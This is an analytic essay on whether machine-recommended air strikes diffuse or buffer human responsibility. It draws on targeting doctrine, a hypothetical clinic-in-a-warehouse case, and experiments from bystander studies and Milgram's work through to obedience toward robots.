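# Diffusion of responsibility and moral buffering in machine-recommended strikes

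## How a strike is approved and what diffusion of responsibility means

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each person in a group to feel less responsible for an outcome because others share the task. Social psychologists first studied it in bystanders who did not help a stranger in distress. It bears on air strikes because analysts, lawyers, a commander and a pilot each do part of the work in a modern strike, and software now does a part too. Writers usually pair it with the idea of a moral buffer, which is an artefact or procedure, such as a screen interface, that lets its user feel distant from the harm he or she causes. Together, the two ideas raise the concern that people who approve machine-recommended strikes may feel that the decision was never theirs, and that each may assume somebody else has checked.

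The software behind machine-recommended strikes is a decision-support system, which sorts data and recommends an action that a human must approve. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s. Programmers first built them as elaborate decision trees; newer ones learn patterns from large bodies of data. They differ from autonomous weapons, which select and attack a target with no further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes the two by how they lead to harm. If a decision-support system mistakes a civilian for a fighter, the mistake causes no harm until a person accepts the output and acts on it. The outcome therefore depends heavily on that person's state of mind.

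Armed forces use these systems widely in 2026. According to the Pentagon's AI chief, one American platform, the Maven Smart System, has replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes operational use by US forces in Iran and growing use by states in Ukraine and in Gaza, where Israel's forces reportedly used a system called Lavender. The memo also notes that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that only makes recommendations.

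### One target, from nomination to release

In a hypothetical case, the target is a warehouse on the edge of a town. A militia stored rockets there until last winter. In spring the militia left and a charity opened a clinic on the ground floor, but nobody who will handle the target knows this.

The target now enters a review chain, the sequence of people and offices it passes through before a strike. The steps below follow two sources. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out American targeting doctrine. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), by the legal scholar Ekelhof, describes NATO practice, drawing on doctrine, exercises and talks with over fifty practitioners.

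**Nomination.** The system combines satellite images, phone data and intercepted messages, and puts the warehouse fourteenth on a ranked list. The analyst sees a line with a confidence level of, say, 91 per cent, the sources behind it and a first estimate of civilian harm, the format used in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's worked example. She trusts that the images are recent and that lorries arriving at night are a sign of the same activity here as at the sites the system learned from, although clinics also get deliveries. She may be unable to tell from the screen what the 91 per cent measures. She also relies on the list itself, because a system that sets priorities affects which potential targets its user looks at, as Blanchard and Bruun note.

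Once somebody nominates the warehouse, it gets an electronic folder containing the intelligence, planning data and legal notes. Almost everyone involved later will work from this folder or a summary of it. Ekelhof distinguishes between the two checks that come next. Vetting is a check of whether the intelligence is correct and the target is used as described in the folder. Validation covers whether a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, whether the site is politically or culturally sensitive, and what would happen if it were not struck.

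In the American version, vetting is optional. The commander requests it for targets that run a high risk of mischaracterisation or that may have both civilian and military uses, because vetting every target would overwhelm the intelligence agencies. A warehouse at 91 per cent may well not qualify. The commander does not have to follow the agencies' answers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that vetting is not there "to reduce or share in the risk of a strike", presumably because some commanders have treated it as if it were.

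**The estimate of civilian harm.** A trained analyst estimates what the planned weapon would do to nearby people and buildings. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) lists five levels of analysis, from an initial look to a casualty estimate. The course takes five training days, and analysts must score at least 80 per cent on each of two exams to qualify. The analyst sees an aimpoint, a choice of weapons and how far each weapon's effects reach.

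He also checks the no-strike list, a register of protected places. In an instruction they have since revised, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) required a check against the latest list before any attack and made medical facilities one of its core categories. They also warned that automated estimation tools depend on accurate entries. The clinic is not on the list, so the estimator concentrates on the houses across the road and finds that they are out of range. He accepts without checking that the warehouse is full of rockets, and his estimate is correct only if it is.

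A military lawyer advises the commander but does not make the decision. The lawyer assesses whether the target is a military objective and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. For example, the lawyer may conclude that a night strike on a warehouse is lawful if the warehouse holds rockets and has no people in it at night. The lawyer can check whether that conclusion follows from the information in the target folder, but has to rely on the folder for most of that information.

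In NATO practice the target goes before a board, where the chief targeting officer, the lawyer and others brief the commander. Ekelhof describes the commander as having a real choice at this point to approve the target, reject it or suspend it for lack of intelligence. American doctrine also forbids basing the decision on a casualty number alone, and sends the most sensitive cases up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. But staff condense each folder into a short brief, and the commander approves a prioritised list on which the warehouse is one item. The commander trusts that each earlier office did its work and that the brief leaves out nothing that matters.

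**Weapon release.** *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post by Ekelhof on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes an F-16 pilot dropping a satellite-guided bomb on a military compound on a night of heavy cloud and rain. The pilot has a target description, coordinates, a harm estimate and a weather forecast, but typically does not see the target. The pilot flies to within range, the on-board computer indicates the best moment, and the pilot presses the release switch. The pilot does not gather intelligence or make a legal analysis. A strike on the warehouse would go the same way. Afterwards, the pilot may be able to confirm only that the bomb hit the intended spot.

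Doctrine calls this slower process deliberate targeting. Targets that turn up unexpectedly go through dynamic targeting, which follows much the same steps in far less time. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may take a target from detection to attack with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". In such missions the pilot may not know what kind of target it is.

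Article 36, a campaign group, holds that pressing a button on a computer's cue, without understanding what one is attacking, is not human control in any substantive sense. Ekelhof replies in the ICRC post that focusing on the pilot looks for control in the wrong place, because control is distributed among several people who make the critical decisions at several points, often before anyone has chosen a weapon. This seems right as a description of how armed forces work. Diffusion of responsibility is the further claim that dividing the work makes each person feel less responsible. An organisation could divide a task among six people who each feel fully answerable, so whether division has this effect must be tested by experiment.

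### Where the idea of diffusion comes from

The founding experiment on diffusion of responsibility is in Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). It was prompted by the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 neighbours had reportedly watched without calling the police. The newspaper behind that figure later conceded that it had exaggerated. Darley and Latané suspected that the neighbours failed to act because there were so many onlookers, whereas commentators blamed apathy and urban alienation.

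They recruited 72 students, most of them women, for what they called a discussion of personal problems. Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom that carried one voice at a time. The other voices were recordings. In one, a man mentioned early on that he was prone to seizures, and in his second turn he began to choke and beg for help. The student could not hear how anyone else responded. The experimenters varied how many others the student believed were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

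| Bystanders, counting the student | Reported before the victim's voice cut off | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The groups were small, with 13 students each in the first and last rows and 26 in the middle one, but the effect was large. Every student who believed she was alone eventually reported, compared with 62 per cent of those who believed that four others were listening.

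Darley and Latané checked whether having more bystanders made up for each one being less likely to help. If each of *n* bystanders helps with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With the figures in the table, this gives 85 per cent for one bystander, 86 for two and 84 for five. By the time his voice cut off, the victim was about as likely to have been helped with five bystanders as with one. In the first minute he was less likely to get help with five, because each of them hesitated for longer.

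They offered three reasons. Bystanders share the duty to help, so each feels it less. The bystanders would also share any blame for not helping. And a bystander who cannot see the others may assume that one of them has already acted. The third reason fits the review chain best, because our analyst cannot watch the estimator or the lawyer at work and can easily assume that they are looking into whatever troubles her.

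The experiment provides weaker evidence about feelings than the paper's summary suggests. The summary says that the presence of others reduced feelings of personal responsibility, but the experiment measured how quickly students responded. When students later completed a checklist of their thoughts, their answers did not differ between conditions, and those in the larger groups denied that the other listeners had affected them. The loss of felt responsibility is a plausible inference from their behaviour, and it is a reason to be wary of asking reviewers whether their colleagues' presence changes how carefully they check.

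The students were also strangers with no assigned job, facing an emergency they could hear. Strike reviewers have defined duties, and they get no such signal from the clinic in the warehouse. Having an assigned duty should weaken diffusion, but the lack of a signal should strengthen it, because failing to look feels like much less of an omission when nothing seems wrong.

Darley and Latané also kept the experimenter out of earshot so that no obviously responsible person was present. Their result therefore applies to equals, not to cases where a person or machine with authority has already given a judgment. Attributing the act to such an authority is called displacement of responsibility. The analyst's responsibility has diffused if she signs because the lawyer will look at the folder next, but she has displaced it if she signs because the system gave 91 per cent and she does not think it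 her place to argue. Diffusion should increase with the number of reviewers and disappear when there is only one, whereas displacement can occur even when a person is alone at a screen.

### Four things that can come apart

"Responsibility" covers several things that researchers measure in different ways, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

The *sense of agency* is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, their effects. *Felt responsibility* is how responsible a person says they are for an outcome. *Observer blame* is how much blame or punishment other people assign. *Responsibility in law or ethics* is what a person is answerable for, regardless of how anyone feels about it.

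Suppose the bomb hits the warehouse and kills eleven patients. The pilot had little sense of agency when he pressed the switch, because he did it when the computer indicated and it hardly felt like his own act. A week later he sees photographs of the clinic and feels crushing responsibility. The analyst's sense of agency was intact, since she had rejected twenty other nominations that morning and accepted this one deliberately, but she feels little responsibility because three people reviewed the target after her. The public, reading that an analyst approved it, may blame her more than anyone, or may blame the software and hardly blame her at all.

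To decide who was responsible for a strike, an investigator would ask what each person knew, what each should have found out, and whose job it was to check. The findings might not match how people feel. The commander might feel untroubled despite being responsible for a great deal, and a pilot who was responsible for nothing might be unable to sleep. So an experiment showing that a machine's advice lowers people's sense of agency doesn't show that they feel less responsible, let alone that they are less responsible.

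### Automation bias is a different problem

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. Blanchard and Bruun define it similarly, as trusting automated outputs over one's own critical judgement, and warn that it can turn the human into a "passive approver". Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect it to be worst when work is fast and the system combines several analytical steps into one recommendation.

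Automation bias is often mentioned alongside diffusion, but it concerns what the reviewer believes, whereas diffusion concerns whose decision the strike seems to be. Asking the analyst whether the warehouse holds rockets and who decided to strike it would separate the two. An analyst with automation bias gets the first answer wrong because she never looked for anything that might contradict the screen, though she may sincerely answer "I did" to the second. Another analyst sees people queuing outside the building in a daytime image and reasonably doubts that it is a rocket store, but she supposes that the estimator will sort it out, and signs.

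In practice each can contribute to the other, since someone who thinks the decision belongs to someone else has less reason to look for contrary evidence. But they call for different remedies. Showing the first analyst the daytime image might have stopped the strike, but the second analyst had already seen it.

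## How an interface can act as a moral buffer

An analyst who approves a target despite her doubts may be leaving the decision to her colleagues. Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that people in this position may also leave it to the computer. Her case study was the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that its controller can redirect in flight with a mouse click. In *Ethical and social issues in the design of weapon control computer interfaces* (2003), she worried that a "user-friendly" screen for such a weapon could act as a moral buffer and let people decide quickly without properly considering the consequences. She returned to the idea in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) and applied it to decision-support systems more generally in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface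 Design* (2006).

An interface is the hardware and software through which a person monitors and controls a machine. Puscas (2022) points out in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the interface is an operator's only sensory connection with a distant system. Its designer therefore determines much of what the operator perceives of a strike.

### Cummings's argument

Cummings describes four ways an interface might weaken its user's sense of responsibility. The most familiar is distance from the harm. A missile controller may sit more than 1,000 miles from the target. Cummings cites Dave Grossman, a military historian and psychologist, who argues that people resist killing less the further they are from the victim. Grossman adds that a video screen or thermal sight creates a separate "mechanical" distance. Cummings also cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in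 which more people refused to give electric shocks when they could see the person receiving them.

Users may also come to see the machine as an agent with a will. Sarter and Woods, who studied automation in airline cockpits, called this perceived animacy. It tends to arise when a system does a lot without human input and gives little feedback. Pilots asked "What is it doing?" and "Why did it do that?" about their flight computers, as people normally would about a colleague.

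People who see a computer as having a will can also see it as having authority. Cummings has in mind commanders, who are supposed to give the orders. If they treat the computer as a legitimate authority, it becomes in effect their superior, and they can tell themselves that they were only following its recommendation.

Finally, people may treat the computer as another member of the group. Psychologists have found that people put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, a tendency called social loafing. Cummings thinks it likely that people offload responsibility onto the computer as they do onto human colleagues, though she says this needs much more research. If she is right, responsibility can diffuse even when an analyst works without a second human reviewer. Diffusion would then be hard to distinguish from displacement onto an authority. Researchers could try to separate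 the two by telling some users that the software is an untested prototype. That should weaken displacement, which depends on users seeing the machine as an authority, but it need not weaken diffusion, since people can share a task with a beginner.

Any long-range weapon, including a cannon, separates its user from the target. The rest of the argument applies only to machines that appear to judge or act for themselves, so evidence that distance makes killing easier does little to support that part.

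### Moral buffers and moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura used "moral disengagement" for the ways people switch off self-censure while doing harm. Cummings treats a moral buffer as a related but different thing, which makes it less clear who is responsible and so can be a "conduit" for disengagement. In the warehouse case, the ranked list is the buffer, and the analyst's thought that the system chose the target is the disengagement. Another analyst could use the same list and feel fully responsible. People can also disengage without any artefact, for example by deciding that the victims deserve it.

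The distinction is useful because a designer can change an analyst's screen but not her conscience. Cummings does not keep to it consistently, however. In the abstract of her 2006 paper, she calls a moral buffer "a form of psychological distancing", which would make it a state of the user's mind. Moral buffers would then make people feel distant by definition. If a buffer is an artefact, someone has to compare different screens to find out which ones have this effect.

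### A hospital tool, a cartoon dog and two shootdowns

Cummings's best example is APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), a scoring tool that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommend it for consultation only, so that doctors still decide whether to withdraw life support. But Cummings describes how overworked staff could come to rely on the tool more because it is usually right, treating its output first as a rule of thumb and then as the default. A doctor can then feel that the computer decided to end treatment, although nobody gave it that power.

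APACHE predicts well for groups of patients, but not for individuals. The same is true of the 91 per cent score beside the warehouse. If it is well calibrated, about nine in every hundred nominations with that score are wrong, but it does not identify which ones. Somebody still has to judge this particular building, and treating the score as a default hides that need. The APACHE example also separates authority from distance, since the doctor may be standing next to the patient. But it is only a warning about what could happen, as Cummings cites no hospital where doctors came to feel this way.

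Her most memorable example is a planning tool for missile strikes with a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature. She thinks the dog could make planning people's deaths feel like playing a video game. She considers the defence that it might relieve planners' stress, but answers that making the task more fun is the wrong way to do that. She reports no test of the dog's effect, though it would be easy to give people the same planning task with and without it and ask how responsible they felt. The effect, if any, is probably much smaller than that of a ranked list, which affects what planners think there is to decide.

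The other two examples involve real deaths. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard. In Cummings's account, the investigation found nothing wrong with the ship's hardware or software, and blamed an overly complex display. The controllers thought the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing. The display did not show the airliner's rate of climb or descent, so during combat they had to calculate it from successive altitude readings, in their heads or on scratch pads.

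This is good evidence that a bad display can lead to deaths, but it hardly supports the idea of a moral buffer. The controllers were wrong about what the aircraft was doing, and nothing in Cummings's account suggests they thought that somebody else, or the computer, had decided to fire.

During the 2003 war in Iraq (Cummings's paper gives the year as 2004), units using the Patriot, a US Army air-defence missile system, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Cummings writes that the displays were confusing and often incorrect, and that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. They also lacked training in "management by exception", in which the machine goes ahead unless a person objects. An operator can then cause a death by doing nothing, and failing to object feels less like a choice than giving an order. But with ten seconds and an unreliable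 display, even an operator who felt fully responsible could have failed to prevent the shootdowns, so they don't show that a moral buffer was at work. Cummings says the problem in both military cases goes deeper than usability, but most of what she reports about them concerns usability.

A veto also differs from the approval that a strike on the warehouse needs. That difference could shrink if analysts came to need a reason to reject a recommendation but none to accept it, which is the kind of drift Cummings fears with APACHE.

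### How good is her evidence?

Cummings's claim that people shift responsibility onto computers relies on Friedman and Millett's interviews with 29 male computer science undergraduates. The students held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors, which Cummings finds telling because they knew a lot about computers and might be expected to blame them least. But the sample is small and narrow. A bigger problem is that the students were giving their views about computers and had not just harmed somebody by following one, so their answers are closer to observer blame than to felt responsibility. People can also hold a machine responsible without feeling any less responsible themselves, as when a driver blames the brakes for an accident and still feels terrible about it.

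Grossman's evidence on distance is weaker than it looks. His well-known curve shows resistance to killing starting high at hand-to-hand range and falling through bayonet, pistol, rifle and sniper ranges to bombers and artillery. But the axes have no units, only labels running from "close" to "far" and from "low" to "high", so the curve illustrates his hypothesis rather than plotting measurements. Grossman also drew heavily on the claim by S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian, that only about 15 to 25 per cent of American riflemen in the Second World War fired at the enemy. Later historians doubted that Marshall had collected the figures.

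Even if the figures were sound, the comparison would not separate the effect of distance from that of group pressure and authority. Grossman reports virtually no refusals to fire from long range, but artillery and bomber crews work in teams, often with superiors present, so a gunner may fire because the victims are far away or because refusing in front of the crew is difficult. *Drones, information technology, and distance* (Coeckelbergh, 2013) notes that Grossman himself counts authority and the group among the influences on killing.

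Cummings ran an experiment on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* cites it as evidence of automation bias, because of what operators did when the computer's recommendations were wrong. The experiment doesn't show who the operators thought had made the decision.

### Killing ladybugs by video link

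In 2017, Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, and colleagues published what they described as the first experiment on whether remoteness increases killing. They could not ask people to kill each other, so they used ladybugs, which most people like. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, 317 undergraduates believed they were testing a machine that ground up insects. Each student got ten ladybugs in plastic capsules and had to kill at least two. Some students sat two feet from the machine, while others operated it from another room and saw and heard it by videoconference. The machine was fake, and no ladybugs died.

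Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer ladybugs than those on the video link. The researchers told some of the remote students that the machine was in California and others that it was in Virginia, which made little difference, according to *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), a university release in CSUN Today. Using a screen to kill from a few metres away therefore seems to have had about as much effect as using one from across the continent. This fits Cummings's concern with interfaces better than Grossman's curve, on which resistance to killing keeps falling as distance increases.

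Much of the same team repeated the experiment with two conditions in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (Katz, McManus and colleagues, 2026). After excluding ten students who had not believed that the ladybugs were dying, they analysed how 205 students rated their feelings on nine-point scales.

| Average | Same room | Video link |
|---|---|---|
| Ladybugs killed beyond the required two | 4.37 | 4.96 |
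| Negative emotion about the task | 5.91 | 5.06 |
| Felt distance from the machine and insects | 4.17 | 5.12 |

The remote students felt less bad, by 0.42 standard deviations. They also killed slightly more, by 0.18 standard deviations, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.46, so this difference could easily be chance. It could also be real, because Katz and colleagues chose their sample size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.40, and a study of that size will often miss a smaller one. In the 2017 experiment, the difference in killing was significant but the difference in emotion was not. Both effects were in the same direction in both studies, so remoteness probably has a modest effect on each.

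Katz and colleagues also estimated how much of the difference in killing emotion might explain. Being remote lowered negative emotion by 0.85 points, and each point less of negative emotion went with about 0.71 more ladybugs killed. Multiplying these gives about 0.6 ladybugs, roughly the whole difference between the groups. This is consistent with the screen blunting emotion and so permitting more killing, but the students reported their emotions after they had finished, when those who had killed many ladybugs had a motive to play down how bad they felt. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the order of events is unclear.

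The researchers are also rightly cautious about generalising from students and insects to war. The experiments differ further from machine-recommended strikes because no software told the students which ladybugs to kill and nobody else had to approve. They therefore tested the effect of remoteness, but not of the machine's apparent will, its authority or its place in the group. The questionnaire measured how upset the students were, but not how responsible they felt.

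Distance from the target also can't explain much of software's effect on how responsible staff in a strike cell feel, because they are often far from the target whether a colleague or a program nominated it. If they feel less responsible for the program's nominations, the cause must be something about how they see the program.

### When the camera brings the target closer

Drone crews look like a counterexample to the claim about remoteness. *Drone Personnel* (2017) argues that psychological studies and crews' own testimony undermine a 2010 campaign report's claim that crews "perceive mere blips on screens". *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021) also disputes that physical distance makes pilots indifferent, and points out that people have killed at a distance since the Paleolithic.

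Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, starts out sympathetic to the idea that distance makes killing easier, then revises it. Bomber crews in the Second World War saw a city and smoke, but a drone pilot can zoom in on particular people and see what they do all day. One American colonel described watching parents with their children and kids playing soccer. Coeckelbergh calls this "empathic bridging" because the pilot can imagine the lives of the people on the screen. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) goes further, arguing that because remote operators see people up close while facing no danger themselves, they lack the "moral permission" to kill that danger usually gives a fighter. Distance might then make killing weigh more heavily, which would fit the distress that some drone crews report.

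This is a good objection to the idea that screens always create distance. But it applies only to people who watch the video, and in the warehouse case the commander and the pilot don't watch it.

An operator can also see harm without feeling that they chose it. A camera operator might watch a man for three weeks, learn to recognise his children and feel sick when the missile lands, yet still think that the software picked the man out and that senior officers made the decision. Having had no say could even make the experience worse. Coeckelbergh concedes that empathic bridging does not generally stop operators from killing. This could be because they feel for the victim but do not regard the decision as theirs, or because they think the killing is justified.

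The reply makes Cummings's theory harder to refute. If an operator's distress doesn't count as evidence against a moral buffer, her supporters need to say what would. A fair test would show all participants the same video, vary only whether a person or a program had proposed the target, and then ask them who made the decision.

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) asks how much of a target's humanity operators should experience, given that too little invites moral disengagement and too much risks moral injury, the lasting distress of having done what one believes to be wrong. It suggests that AI could limit how much disturbing footage each operator sees, and could spread the footage across a team so that the team collectively witnesses everything. This might well protect the operators, but it would also be a deliberate moral buffer, since each operator could assume that a colleague had seen the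 worst of it.

### From the operator's screen to the commander's conscience

Later writers have kept Cummings's worry but changed the explanation for it or the person it applies to. Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021) connects a machine's apparent will with its authority, drawing on Lucy Suchman's studies of how people interact with machines. We cannot see other people's thoughts, so we interpret their actions by guessing at their intentions. We do the same with a machine whose workings we cannot see, and we assume there is a good reason for its output. The machine then comes to look like an expert and its user like a novice. On this account, a system could gain authority because people do not understand it, whereas the system in Cummings's APACHE example gains authority by being right.

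Schwarz compares an operator who receives a dubious order from a commander with one who receives a dubious recommendation from software. The first operator probably knows something about the commander's background, preferences and biases, and can use that knowledge to judge whether to object. The second has no comparable knowledge of the software. Experience with the system might help, but frequent updates make it hard to form a stable idea of how it behaves.

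Cummings was writing for designers and hoped they could avoid building moral buffers. Schwarz is much less hopeful, and argues that people's capacity to feel the weight of a decision may weaken as they make more decisions through such systems. A single laboratory session could not test that claim, because it concerns change over years. Schwarz does cite a 2017 master's thesis by Ilse Verdiesen, which found that military personnel attribute a mind and agency to autonomous weapons. This finding supports the part of the argument about perceived agency, but it does not show whether the same people feel less responsible themselves.

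Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US defence institute, is about commanders and other leaders. Filler accepts that high-definition surveillance often creates intimacy instead of detachment, but sees danger in the layers of computation, confidence scores and procedural checks between a leader and the use of force. Filler calls these layers "moral insulation" and compares their effect to a "moral car wash" from which leaders emerge feeling that the violence was technically authorised and not personally theirs. The algorithm becomes a "synthetic scapegoat". In Filler's view, none of this reduces a leader's responsibility, just as a ship's captain is still responsible for a collision that happens while the captain is asleep.

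This version extends the idea of a moral buffer to people who may never touch the software. The commander in the warehouse case does not need to see the analyst's screen, because a brief that mentions 91 per cent and three completed checks could have the same effect. Filler argues for this from military ethics and history, and offers no measurements of how commanders feel. Filler also points out that AI systems can record the information people considered and the options they rejected. Such records could weaken the buffer, because a commander who knew that a log would show the daytime image of the queue, and the few seconds he spent on it, might not feel very insulated.

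## Obedience experiments with robots and computers in authority

Cummings worries that commanders may come to treat a computer as their superior. The best-known evidence of what people will do for an authority comes from the obedience experiments that psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. The authority was a man in a grey technician's coat. Researchers have since put robots in that role. In some experiments people obeyed the robot about half as often as they obeyed a person, and in one they obeyed both equally.

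### What Milgram did

In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram describes advertising in New Haven for participants in a memory study that paid $4 for an hour. In a rigged draw, each participant became the "teacher", and a mild-mannered accountant who was in on the deception became the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room. He told the teacher to give the learner an electric shock for each wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The thirty switches ran from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, apart from a 45-volt sample that each teacher felt beforehand.

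In the standard version, the teacher heard the learner's recorded protests through the wall. The learner grunted at 75 volts, demanded to leave at 150, screamed at 270 and fell silent after 330. If the teacher balked, the experimenter used up to four prods in a fixed order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". Of 40 teachers, 25 continued to 450 volts. Psychiatrists who were told the procedure had expected about one person in a thousand to do so. The teachers who obeyed were often visibly upset, and on average they reported slightly more tension than those who refused.

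### Distance, absence and somebody else's switch

Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment, most of them with 40 participants. The counts below come from *Meta-Milgram* (2014), in which Haslam, Loughnan and Perry checked his results against the handwritten data sheets.

| Version | Went to 450 volts | Stopped earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in another room, no voice | 26 of 40 | 35% |
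| Learner in another room, voice heard | 25 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 60% |
| Teacher holds learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 70% |
| Experimenter leaves, reachable by telephone | 9 of 40 | 77.5% |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Another person presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 7.5% |

Cummings writes that 70 per cent refused when the learner was "in sight", compared with 35 per cent when he was remote. The 35 per cent is correct, but the 70 per cent comes from the version in which the teacher had to force the learner's hand onto a metal plate. When the learner only sat in the same room, 60 per cent refused, an increase of 25 percentage points over the remote version, not 35. She also describes the remote learner as completely out of contact, although he pounded on the wall at 300 volts. Her general point that more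 people refuse when the learner is in sight still holds. The extra effect of touching him is less certain because the difference was only four people.

It is harder to tell why closeness to the learner mattered. Milgram thought that a visible victim is harder to put out of mind. But he also noticed that putting the learner in another room leaves the teacher alone with the experimenter, and the two can start to feel like a team. A strike cell has much the same arrangement, with the target far away and colleagues and superiors close by. These versions of the experiment can't separate the effect of the victim's distance from the effect of the authority's closeness. Grossman's comparison of gunners and infantrymen has the same problem.

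In Milgram's experiments, distance from the authority reduced obedience about as much as closeness to the victim did. Only 9 of 40 participants continued to the highest shock when the experimenter left the room and was available by telephone, and 15 did so when the instructions were recorded. A recommendation on a screen is more like the recorded instructions than like an experimenter in the room.

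In one version of Milgram's experiment, which looks more like a review chain, the teacher only read out the word pairs while an accomplice gave the shocks. Of 40 teachers, 37 stayed to the end, and they excused themselves by saying that the man at the switch was responsible. Milgram concluded that people find it easy to ignore responsibility when they are an intermediate link in a chain of harmful action. The analyst who nominates the warehouse is such a link. But this is fairly weak evidence about feelings, because the teachers gave their excuses afterward, and quitting may also have seemed less useful to them when somebody else was giving the shocks.

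### Three explanations and what they predict for machines

Milgram explained obedience by the agentic state, in which a person sees himself as an instrument for carrying out somebody else's wishes and so stops regarding himself as responsible. He still has moral concerns, but they are about how well he is doing the job. This is a strong form of displacement of responsibility. If Milgram is right, people will obey a machine if they grant it the right to give instructions, and they will then feel that the act was not theirs.

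Milgram also described "counter-anthropomorphism", in which people treat a human arrangement as if no human were behind it. When teachers were told that "the experiment" required them to continue, they did not ask whose experiment it was. One kept repeating that it had to go on. Cummings fears that people will attribute a will to a machine, whereas these teachers had lost sight of the experimenter's will. Staff who talk about what "the system" needs could similarly lose sight of the officers who decided how to use it.

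The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam who recounted Milgram's results) argue that teachers continued because they identified with science and thought the study worthwhile, not because they had become instruments. They call this theory engaged followership. With a colleague, they asked psychologists and students to rate how strongly a teacher in each of 15 versions would identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience was higher in the versions where raters expected more identification with the experimenter. The ratings were outsiders' guesses about participants' loyalties, so they support the theory only indirectly. The theory predicts that it matters little whether a person or a machine gives the instruction, as long as the instruction clearly serves a cause that people believe in. It also allows that people who follow the instruction may feel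 fully responsible, and even proud.

Alternatively, many teachers may not have believed the shocks were real. Haslam and colleagues note that Milgram's own records suggest participants found some versions hard to take seriously, and that recordings show the experimenter often going beyond his four scripted prods. If disbelief explains much of the obedience, participants should also obey a robot at high rates, since a robot ordering electric shocks looks even more like a stunt. But those rates would reveal little about willingness to harm anyone.

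High obedience is consistent with all three explanations, so counting how many participants finish cannot establish what they felt. Researchers who measure brain responses and perceived timing under orders address that question more directly.

### Robots in charge

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Placing robots in positions of authority*, used a tedious task instead of electric shocks. Participants changed the extensions of computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes, in batches that grew from 10 files to 5,000. When they wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them on with prods modelled on Milgram's. The experimenter was a person in a lab coat for some participants and Nao, a small, childlike-looking humanoid robot, for others. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, 86 per cent obeyed the person and 46 per cent obeyed the robot.

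Many of the same researchers varied the machine in *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016). The share of participants who finished was 38 per cent with a disc-shaped robot and 50 per cent with a machine resembling a computer server, compared with 46 per cent with the humanoid Nao. The groups were too small for these differences to mean much, and the researchers detected no effect of the robot's body. This result is relevant to targeting systems, which have no body. The researchers also did not find that obedience depended on whether participants thought the robot was acting by itself or under remote control.

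*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) used a task closer to an analyst's work. Ninety-one cadets at the US Air Force Academy searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles while a human or robot coach gave feedback. They could move on to a test when they felt ready, but the coach urged them to keep practising the first four times they tried. Cadets with a human coach kept practising for 28 minutes after first asking to stop, compared with 8 to 11 minutes for those with a robot. A robot six feet tall was no more effective than a modified vacuum cleaner. Civilians in a companion experiment behaved similarly, so military training did not seem to make people more deferential to robots.

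Only one of these experiments involved apparent harm to another person. In *Obedience to robot* (2023), Grzyb, Maj and Doliński had a professor or a humanoid robot tell participants to shock someone in the next room, with 20 participants in each group. For ethical reasons, the procedure ended at the tenth button, or 150 volts. In both groups, 90 per cent pressed all ten buttons, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*. Two people refused the professor, at the seventh and ninth buttons, and two refused the robot, both at the eighth.

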